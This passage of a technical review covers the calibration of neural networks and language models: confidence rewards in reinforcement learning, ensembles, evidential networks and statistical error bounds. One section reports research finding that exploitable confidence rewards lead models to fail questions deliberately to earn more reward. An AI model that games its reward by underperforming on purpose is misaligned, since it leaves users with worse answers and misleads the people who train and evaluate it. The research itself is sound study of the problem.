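| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Some extra confidence would be reasonable in ordinary use, because a model's answer is usually the one it gave the highest probability. But this test put all four options into the conversation as the model's replies, including the three wrong ones. A fairer comparison used a free-text version of the same questions, where the models produced the answers themselves. The difference was smaller there, but still 7.5 to 19.6 points for the open models.

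The result suggests copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking for a confidence estimate, which requires no retraining. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method, but it barely changed the ECE for Qwen3 4B with P(True). The change mostly lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. This improves calibration because these models are overconfident to begin with, but it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model.

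### Why rewards for right answers raise confidence

Developers now use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to train models heavily on maths and programming tasks, where a program can check the result. The model writes several solutions, correct ones get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the training algorithm makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely.

Such a reward favours certainty even where it isn't justified. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, where A is the right answer to 60% of them and B to the rest. If the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its sample agreement is calibrated and its average reward is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the agreement to 100%, although the answer is right only 60% of the time. Cross-entropy would be lowest at 60% and 40%, but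 this reward is 0 for every wrong answer, however certain the model is.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a related argument about a single question. The average reward equals the total probability the model assigns to correct solutions, so the model can reach the maximum by assigning all its probability to one of them. Spreading the probability over several correct solutions earns just as much, so the reward does not require this collapse, but it does nothing to preserve the model's uncertainty either.

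In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, already an assistant model, was trained on maths problems. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Across five maths benchmarks, a measure limited to the overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy improved from 49% to 60%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. On the AIME 2024 benchmark, the trained model was right 42.5% of the time. An average confidence of 98% would make its ECE there at least 55%, but the paper gives 37%.

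The AUROC of stated percentages for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 61% to 53%, which is close to guessing. Temperature scaling, or any other correction that keeps the order of the scores, could not fix this.

### Rewards for accurate percentages

If the reward causes the problem, developers can change it. A method called RLCR has the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 after its answer and pays

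reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is p² − (c − p)². It is highest when c equals p, so an accurate percentage pays best, and the remaining p² grows with the chance of being right.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the first part of the reward, which scores correctness, is essential. With the Brier part alone, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence gets an average reward of −0.24. It would get 0 for writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence, so training could reward it for getting hard questions wrong. With the correctness part included, the serious attempt gets an average of 0.36 and the nonsense still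 gets 0.

Tan and colleagues proved that combining correctness with the Brier part is safe only if the Brier part counts no more than correctness. If it counts three times as much, the serious attempt earns −0.12 and nonsense again earns more. Replacing the Brier part with a logarithmic penalty makes the reward exploitable at any weight. In their experiments, deliberate failure of this kind arose on selected questions in practical data sets when the reward was exploitable.

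Training with the RLCR reward can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an equivalent reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. On factual questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. The trained model's confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, where lower is better, compared with 0.230 for stating 35.8% confidence in every answer.

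The same group also trained a model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, which could trigger a search before the answer was final. The marker appeared in 59% of wrong answers after training, up from 38%. It can't be calibrated because it has no numerical value, but unlike a percentage at the end, it shows where in the reasoning the uncertainty arose.

### Separating reasoning from confidence

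Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single reward combines them. Solutions that a model is more confident in tend to be right more often, so training for accuracy raises its average confidence. If the model is overconfident, training for calibration has to lower that average, and it can do so by making the confident, mostly right solutions less likely. Training for the two goals then pushes the same weights in opposite directions.

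Their method, DCPO, gives each part of the reply its own reward. Correctness alone determines the updates for the reasoning and the answer, and a confidence reward determines those for the percentage. On the five maths benchmarks, the stated percentages of Qwen3-8B compared as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
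| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Either method achieved most of the gain in calibration. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point in this table, so the loss is less clear than argued. The loss was larger on AIME 2024, where RLCR reached 33% and the reward for right answers 40%, but that competition has only 30 problems. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of training for right answers only and reduced the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. Guo, Gu and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy with the combined reward on factual questions, so the conflict doesn't always reduce accuracy much in practice.

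The confidence reward in DCPO penalises the plain distance |c − target|, which can encourage overconfidence when the target is a single outcome. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, reporting 100% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.4, while reporting 60% gives 0.48. Tan and colleagues criticise the method for this reason. Ma and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing the single outcome with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. When they removed this share from the target, the ECE rose only from 0.128 to 0.138.

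A well-designed reward can still fail if the model never generates the percentages it should report. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question from three models. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was similarly high for wrong answers.

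Reinforcement learning trains a model only on what it writes, and the training signal towards each confidence percentage is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If "30%" appears once in a thousand replies, the signal towards it is at most a thousandth of the difference in reward, even on questions where 30% is correct. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a method that rewards calibrated confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but the model's confidence did not get better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, as measured by AUROC. The model had moved between a few high values until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

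One remedy is ordinary training before reinforcement learning, on replies whose confidence percentages cover the whole scale. Each percentage is the average of the model's success rate on the question over 50 attempts and the outcome of that reply, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, a right reply gets 80% and a wrong one 30%. Averaged over all replies, this gives the correct 60%. On 16 benchmarks, this training improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for five reinforcement learning methods, with comparable accuracy.

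### Agents on long tasks

A model working as an agent takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state how likely its attempt at a simulated household task was to succeed, at every step of the task. The final outcome served as the label for every step, and a Brier reward scored each stated probability against it. Hathidara tried four variants of this reward.

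Training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly by lowering the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated this figure as its confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so the weakest of them did no better than this constant estimate.

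The first three steps are a fairer test, because about 20% of attempts succeed and long failures don't dominate the count. Always predicting 20% would give a Brier score of 0.161 on these steps, while the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157. Among the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that such figures combine. The trained agents became better at recognising hard tasks, even at the first step, where the untrained agent had stated exactly 50% for every task in one test. They did not become detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second environment, a text adventure, they improved somewhat at this, but only early in the attempt. An operator could use these percentages to decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but they are much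 weaker grounds for stopping an attempt halfway.

### How often frontier models guess

The training experiments above used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. For the leading commercial models, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related figure, which it calls the hallucination rate. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on many topics and allows a model to decline:

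guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The October figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
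|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 4% |

These large differences in abstention don't show which model is best calibrated. A model could answer all of 1,000 questions, 700 with a stated confidence of 90% and 300 with a stated confidence of 30%, and get 630 and 90 of them right, respectively. It would be perfectly calibrated, yet its guessing rate would be 100%. Another model could decline 800 of the questions and answer the other 200 with a stated confidence of 99%, getting 170 right. Its guessing rate would be below 4%, but its confidence would be 14 percentage points too high.

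Whether a model declines to answer depends on a cut-off as well as on its confidence. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule from earlier work that makes the cut-off, t, explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a mistake loses three points and a model should decline when its chance of being right is below 75%. With t = 0, a mistake loses nothing and the model should always guess. Two models with identical, calibrated probabilities would guess at very different rates if their training had used different penalties.

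A high guessing rate also does not imply more wrong answers overall, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 18 wrong answers per hundred questions, as does one that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 30% of the rest. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose factual accuracy on the test was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2.

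The guessing rate is still useful to readers who see answers without confidence percentages, since a declined question is then the only warning they get. To measure calibration on the same questions, testers would need a confidence for every answer, including answers to questions the model would otherwise decline.

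## Whether dropout, ensembles and evidential networks do better

Most of the evidence so far concerns the softmax score of a single network. This is arguably the crudest in-model uncertainty estimate, and researchers have developed others specifically to measure what a network has not learned.

These methods rely on a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome, as in the next toss of a coin known to be fair, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often a bent coin lands heads before anyone has tossed it, and more data reduces it. The sensible forecast for heads on the next toss is 50% in both cases, so a single probability cannot distinguish them.

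Several networks together can. Suppose four networks estimate the chance that a sign says 50 km/h and not 80:

| | Estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Image B | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 45 points |

The networks agree that image A is a toss-up, perhaps because the digit is too blurred for anyone to read. They contradict each other about image B, which might show an unfamiliar design. More training images of that design would probably help with B, but not with A. A common formula splits the uncertainty using entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 for a certain outcome to 0.69 for an even chance:

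entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

For image A this gives 0.69 = 0.69 + 0, and for image B 0.69 = 0.20 + 0.49. The average entropy serves as the aleatoric part, and the disagreement, called mutual information, serves as the epistemic part.

### How the methods produce a spread

Ordinary training picks one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network gives every possible set a probability. This probability is proportional to how plausible the set was beforehand (the prior) times how well it explains the training data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. The prediction is the average output over the posterior, and the standard deviation of the outputs is the uncertainty. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

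Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off afterwards, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Running the same image 200 times then gives 200 slightly different answers, which have an average and a spread.

**Deep ensembles.** Here the engineer trains several networks separately, each from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities.

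**Evidential networks.** An evidential network produces a whole distribution over probabilities in one pass. It gives each class k a positive number αₖ, which is 1 plus the "evidence" for that class. With S as the sum of these numbers, the probability of the class and its variance are

pₖ = αₖ / S and variance = pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

Beta distributions with parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) both have a mean of 50%, but the standard deviation is 22 percentage points for the first and 2.5 for the second.

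| Method | What the spread means | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Degree of belief, given the data and the prior | Approximating a distribution over all weights | The prior, the network design and the approximation are adequate |
| Monte Carlo dropout | How much the answer changes under random deletions | One training run, many passes per input | Deletions around one solution imitate the posterior |
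| Deep ensemble | How much the answer depends on chance in training | Training and running every member | Members disagree where data are lacking |
| Evidential network | How much evidence the network's output claims | One training run, one pass | Ordinary labels can teach the right amount of evidence |

The prior matters most where data are scarce. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) illustrates this with a two-outcome experiment, such as tossing a coin. If s of N tosses came up heads, the estimated chance of heads is (s + α) / (N + 2α), where α is the strength of a prior belief that the chance is 50%. After a single toss that lands heads, α = 1 gives 67% and α = 10 gives 52%. As α approaches 0, the estimate approaches 100% with no spread. After thousands of tosses, all three estimates are nearly the same. For an input unlike anything in the training data, N is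 effectively close to zero, so a neural network's estimate depends almost entirely on a prior that nobody chose explicitly.

A spread also misses any error that all the networks share. Suppose the true chance is 90% and three networks estimate 68%, 70% and 72%. Their average squared error splits into a shared part and a part due to disagreement:

0.0403 = 0.0400 + 0.0003

The ensemble's estimate includes only the 0.0003. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) describes an argument, based on a similar decomposition, that popular estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because the shared part can't be calculated in practice.

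### What averaging does to overconfidence

Averaging the members' predictions reduces overconfidence in two ways. It lowers confidence, because the top score of the average can't exceed the average of the members' top scores and falls below it whenever members rank different classes first. It also usually raises accuracy a little, because some of the members' errors cancel out.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured the effect with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They tested it on ordinary images, images with the strongest level of artificial corruption, and images of house numbers, and averaged the results over five repetitions. BatchEnsemble, the fourth method in the table, is designed to replace an ensemble using fewer computing resources, by having the members share most of their weights.

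| | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4% | 55.8% | 32.3% | 89% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1% | 57.8% | 25.1% | 88% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7% | 57.5% | 20.6% | 92% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2% | 54.7% | 30.8% | 89% |

The deep ensemble was the best calibrated throughout. On ordinary images, though, temperature scaling often achieves a similar improvement with one network and one fitted number. On corrupted images, the ensemble removed about a third of the calibration error, leaving 20.6%. If that was all overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence score was about 78% when fewer than 58% of its answers were right.

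BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, which shows that an ensemble method can produce almost no spread, and its results were close to those of the single network. Zamyatin and colleagues note that earlier, more favourable results came from larger networks with much longer training, so the comparison may not hold at that scale.

Averaging always lowers the confidence scores, which helps only if they were too high. If every member is already calibrated, the ensemble's scores drop while its accuracy rises, and it becomes underconfident. This probably explains some of the contradictory earlier findings that Roschewitz and colleagues list, including one that ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. In their own study, ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images.

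### A test with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of a photograph's label, so Grefsrud and colleagues generated their own data. The data are points on a plane, each belonging to one of two overlapping classes. The probability of each class depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so they could compare every estimate with the correct value.

The researchers tested an ensemble of 20 networks, a variant that biases half the members towards each class, a dropout network with 200 passes, an evidential network and two classical Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks. They trained each method on between 250 and 10,000 points, most of which lay within a distance of 20 or 30 from the centre, depending on the data set. They then evaluated the estimates at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, where there were no training data.

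All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful, and more data brought their predictions closer to the true probabilities. As the training set grew, the average uncertainty on ordinary test points fell or stayed level for five of the methods. It rose for the evidential network, although epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data.

Far from the data, the neural methods mostly gave one class a probability of about 100%, with an uncertainty of about zero. The evidential network was slightly less extreme on one data set, with noisy estimates around 90%. The Gaussian process, one of the two classical methods, gave probabilities of about 50% with high uncertainty on both data sets. The other classical method also gave high uncertainty, but its probabilities rose towards 100% with more training data, perhaps because of numerical errors.

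The theorem of Hein and colleagues explains why an ensemble can fail like this. Far enough out, almost every ReLU network gives one class a score near 100%. If a share q of the members favours class 1 there, the ensemble's average is q and its standard deviation is

√(q(1 − q))

The spread is largest, at 50 points, when 10 of the 20 members are on each side, and zero when all 20 are on the same side. The ensemble therefore gives a warning only if its members extrapolate in different directions, and networks trained on the same points usually extrapolate alike. The 20 networks did diverge in one case, on a data set with 5,000 training points, but Grefsrud and colleagues describe this divergence as unusual for a well-trained ensemble.

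At the edges of one data set, where data points were sparse, the networks' extrapolation happened to match the true probabilities. A scientist would still want a warning that these estimates rested on very little evidence, because they would have looked much the same if they had been wrong.

Other settings did not reliably fix the problem. Most of the networks that gave higher uncertainty far from the training data also classified ordinary points poorly. Replacing ReLU with an activation function that levels off sometimes raised the uncertainty, but not consistently across data sets and training sizes.

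Another test used two identical classes, so the correct probability for each was 50% everywhere. The evidential network could learn to predict 50% far from the data, but its uncertainty there was close to zero. The Gaussian process had the same fault once it had enough data, although its earlier estimates had been cautious. Only the other classical method, which models the distribution of the inputs, predicted 50% with high uncertainty in that region.

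Three artificial data sets in two dimensions can't show how often such failures occur with photographs, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising. But there is no reason yet to trust a method in thousands of dimensions if it misses an obvious gap in two. The 2026 paper *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* reports a related problem with real images. A deep ensemble trained on handwritten digits separated them from Japanese characters almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98%. Yet its Brier score was 0.61 on the characters, against 0.01 on the digits, a sign that it remained overconfident on characters it had never learned.

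### Why labels cannot teach the right spread

Evidential networks are attractive because they need only one network instead of an ensemble. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raise the main objection to them in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. Labels can teach a network an ordinary probability, such as a coin's 60% chance of heads, but no label shows how wide the spread around that 60% should be. The coin's chance of heads is fixed, so the spread describes what someone knows about it, which depends on how many tosses they have seen. A loss that compares a prediction with one toss at a time doesn't include the number of tosses.

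The squared error shows what happens instead. Let a network output a distribution over the chance of heads, with mean m and variance v, and let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the loss is the average squared error over that distribution, then

loss = (m − y)² + v

Because the variance only adds to the loss, the best strategy is always v = 0, which means complete certainty about the chance of heads, whether after ten tosses or ten million.

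Developers prevent this collapse with a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, multiplied by a number λ that they choose. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a large family of these losses then aims for. In the usual version with unlimited data, the best output for class k is

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ

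where ηₖ is the true probability of the class. The number of training examples does not appear. For a true probability of 90% in a two-class problem, the formula gives:

| λ | α for the two classes | Probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 and 2 | 83.3% | 10.3 points |
| 0.01 | 91 and 11 | 89.2% | 3.1 points |
| 0.001 | 901 and 101 | 89.9% | 1.0 point |

Someone who started with a uniform prior and saw 90 heads in 100 tosses would arrive at exactly the distribution in the middle row. So with λ = 0.01, the loss trains the network to output the uncertainty of a person who has seen 100 tosses, however much data the network had. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on growing amounts of data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant.

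They also found an error in the 2022 proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0 when it is minus infinity. The squared-error argument doesn't use that step, and the result of Shen and colleagues is proved separately.

Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread with the lowest loss, on a scale from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses it was 0 with λ = 0.00001 and 9.96 with λ = 10, which supports the charge of arbitrariness. But with the larger values of λ the spread did shrink as the tosses accumulated, and the results depend almost entirely on the number of tosses divided by λ. The simulation seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole sample, whereas the losses that Shen and colleagues analysed apply it to every example, so it is weaker evidence that the uncertainty never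 shrinks.

A better loss function may not solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers as the 2022 paper, concludes that no meaningful loss of this kind seems to reward a learner for reporting its true epistemic uncertainty.

### Replies and repairs

Evidential networks can be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Training raises the total evidence on familiar images, and the total is often lower on unfamiliar ones. Ranking images by total evidence can therefore be useful for detection even if the values themselves mean nothing. Shen and colleagues found that smaller values of λ gave better detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, so developers have a practical reason to choose a λ that is unrelated to how much the network has learned.

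*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses an evidential method to model clicks on search results, accepts the criticism and treats the output as a useful heuristic. It uses an entropy term and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing. Treating the output as a heuristic is reasonable for ranking web pages, where a poor estimate does little harm, but harder to defend in a car that uses the estimate to determine whether to act on a road sign.

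Other researchers have tried to fix the method. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives a new loss from Bayesian approximation and limits the evidence a network can output. The density-based method tested on handwritten digits bases the evidence on how dense the training data are around an input. It detected both foreign sets with an AUROC of 99%. However, handwritten digits are an easy case, and Shen and colleagues had found that earlier density-based methods may do poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions.

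Their own remedy uses ensembles again. They train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the whole distribution of their answers. The spread now has a source outside the labels, because it reflects how much the answer changes when the data change. In their experiments, it shrank with more data. The finished network is fast, but the developer still has to train all the others.

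### Whether the spread measures ignorance

Researchers often judge epistemic estimates by how well they detect images unlike the training data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is a good substitute for measuring the reducible error directly. This error, which the paper calls the regret, is the network's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor. Calculating it requires the true label probabilities, so the paper uses data sets with several annotators per image, such as CIFAR-10H, and treats the vote shares as the true probabilities.

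One study ranked fourteen methods, including dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks, by several criteria. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of similar foreign images, and 0.04 with the ranking by detection of very different ones. Detecting foreign images is a different task even for a perfect method, because it depends on which images are common in each set, not on how wrong the network is about them. A high AUROC for detecting house numbers as foreign images is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify where its own probabilities are wrong.

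The two parts of the uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. On two data sets where total error and regret clearly differed, the best possible combination of a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the better of the two estimates alone. Paplhám and colleagues show that a high correlation between the two estimates need not mean that a method has failed, although earlier work had taken it as a sign of failure. On CIFAR-10H, the true quantities themselves had a correlation of 0.87.

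Hoarau asks what an honest spread would look like. Take all inputs for which a method reports the same distribution, with mean m and variance v, and let f be the share that turn out positive. The average squared distance between f and a probability drawn from the distribution is

(f − m)² + v

Hoarau calls the method epistemically calibrated if this distance equals the reported variance v, which requires f = m. A spread that meets this condition therefore adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. If the four networks from the beginning passed this test, "50 km/h" would be right half the time both for images like A and for images like B. The spread would still show where more training data might help, but it wouldn't help a driver who only needs to know how likely the label is to be wrong.

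### Which complaints remain

Ensembles usually reduce overconfidence. They also did so on corrupted images, where temperature scaling fitted on clean images often helps little. Dropout has the same effect to a smaller degree. Neither method eliminates overconfidence on inputs far from the training data, and evidential networks offer no general improvement that would justify trusting their uncertainty values.

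The complaint about missing statistical confidence still applies to these methods, even though they produce intervals that look statistical. A 95% interval from a Bayesian posterior contains 95% of the probability implied by a prior and a model, whereas a tested bound comes from counting errors on held-out data. The two can differ widely. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), intervals from evidential networks that should have contained 90% of the measured values contained between 41% and 81% on several sets of molecules.

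The votes of an ensemble also don't reflect how much the networks have been tested. If five networks all give a sign a score of 99%, their agreement is the same whether the developer has tested them on fifty images or fifty thousand. Adding a sixth network makes the average steadier but adds no test data.

The methods also give a traffic engineer little more to review. Disagreement among the networks is a reason to look at an image again, but it does not show whether dirt, rain or an unusual typeface caused it. A Bayesian neural network's assumptions are explicit, in the form of a prior over its weights, but an engineer cannot judge whether that prior is sensible because there are millions of weights and none of them corresponds to anything on the road.

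## Why a network's probability carries no statistical confidence

Three statements about a traffic sign sound alike but rest on different grounds:

1. This answer has a 99.7% chance of being right.
2. Of 1,000 test answers with scores like this one, 997 were right.
3. At a confidence level of 95%, fewer than 0.77% of all answers with such scores are wrong.

A softmax value is only a claim about a single answer. The network computes it from the pixels and its weights, so it would be 99.7% no matter how many images the developer had tested the network on, even if there were none. The count of 997 requires labelled test images and describes only those images. The bound of 0.77% extends that result to untested images, and the method used to calculate it limits how often such bounds are wrong.

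After post-hoc calibration, a network's score is still only a percentage, with no stated statistical confidence. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of in-model methods such as deep ensembles in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*.

### An upper bound from counting errors

Suppose a network misreads 3 of 1,000 held-out images. The best single estimate of its error rate is 0.3%, but the true rate could well be higher. A network with a true rate of 0.5% would make three errors or fewer in about a quarter of such tests. With a true rate of 1%, this would happen in about one test in a hundred.

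To turn this into a bound, let p be the true error rate and n the number of independent test cases. The chance of making at most k errors is

P(K ≤ k) = Σⱼ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of p at which it has fallen to a chosen level α. For three errors in 1,000 cases and α = 5%, that value is about 0.77%.

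The bound comes out too low only if the sample contains so few errors that a network with this true error rate would produce that few at most 5% of the time. Over repeated samples, the procedure is therefore right at least 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, and saying that this particular network has a 95% chance of an error rate below 0.77% would require a prior belief about error rates.

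*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute, in which the bound, in terms of errors, is the (1 − α) quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The paper uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between both ends and raises the upper end in this example to 0.87%.

An observed error rate of 0.3% can support quite different bounds:

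| Errors / cases | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1,000 | 0.77% | 1.58% |
| 30 / 10,000 | 0.41% | 0.56% |
| 300 / 100,000 | 0.33% | 0.37% |

If the test contains no errors at all, the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives

n = log α / log(1 − p)

To certify an error rate below 0.1% at a confidence level of 95%, a developer needs 2,995 test cases without an error. If one error occurs, the number rises to about 4,740. At a confidence level of 99.99%, an error-free test needs 9,206 cases.

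### What breaks the bound

The formula assumes independent cases, and frames from a video are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 images come from a drive past 25 signs, each visible for 40 frames, and the network reads every frame correctly. The formula then gives a bound of 0.3%. But the frames of one sign may be so alike that the network gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. In that case the test has only 25 independent cases, and the bound is 11.3%.

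Testing many groups at once also weakens the guarantee. If an engineer sorts answers into 20 bins and calculates a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%, even if the bins are independent. Park and colleagues solve this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the bins, so each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. For a bin with three errors in 1,000 cases, the upper bound on the error rate then rises from 0.77% to about 1.2%.

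A similar problem arises if the engineer keeps adding test images until the bound looks good enough, because each check is another chance to stop when the bound looks good only by luck. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, derive wider bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the engineer may stop at any time. The extra width grows very slowly with the number of cases.

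The most serious threat is a difference between the test and the road. A network has no error rate as such, only an error rate for a given mix of inputs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, build this into the definition:

error rate = Σₓ [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0] · O(x)

O(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input x comes up in use. With this definition, the error rate equals the "probability of failure on demand" in the safety standard IEC 61508. If a network misreads 0.2% of signs in dry weather and 2% in rain, its error rate is 0.29% on a test set with 5% rainy images, but 1.1% in a region where half of all driving happens in rain. A bound derived from the test set does not apply to the error rate in that region.

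If only the mix of images changes, and the chance of error on any given image stays the same, engineers can reweight the test cases. The weight of each case is the share of its kind in use divided by the share in the test. In the example, this is about 0.53 for dry images and 10 for rainy ones. Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method, but its margin of error grows with the square of the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, here by a factor of about 360. That factor is a worst case. The guarantee also requires known weights. If engineers have to estimate them, it holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

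In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) treat such assumptions as the link between a theorem and a working machine. They reviewed 104 papers on systems in which software controls physical equipment and extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. Assumptions about neural components were rarely explicit.

### The calibration error is itself an estimate

The ECE also comes from a finite test set, and researchers usually report it as a single number without an interval, so it alone does not show how far to trust the scores.

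Two biases push the measured calibration error in opposite directions. Chance deviations within bins make it too high. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with simulated data from a perfectly calibrated model whose scores resembled those of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. With 200 cases and 15 bins, the measured error was consistently large although the true error was zero.

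Averaging within bins can make the measured calibration error too low. Suppose half the answers in a bin score 81% and are always right, while the other half score 89% and are right 70% of the time. The bin's average score and accuracy are both 85%, so the measured gap is zero, even though both scores are off by 19 percentage points.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning can hide a large calibration error. For any set of bins and any continuous, one-to-one scoring function, it is possible to construct data with a binned calibration error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49, where the maximum is 1. Kumar and colleagues also tested a VGG16 network on ImageNet after correcting its scores with Platt scaling. Its estimated calibration error was about 2 percentage points with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Finer bins also increase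 the estimate's upward bias, so such comparisons need an estimator that subtracts the expected effect of chance, and the paper recommends one from meteorology.

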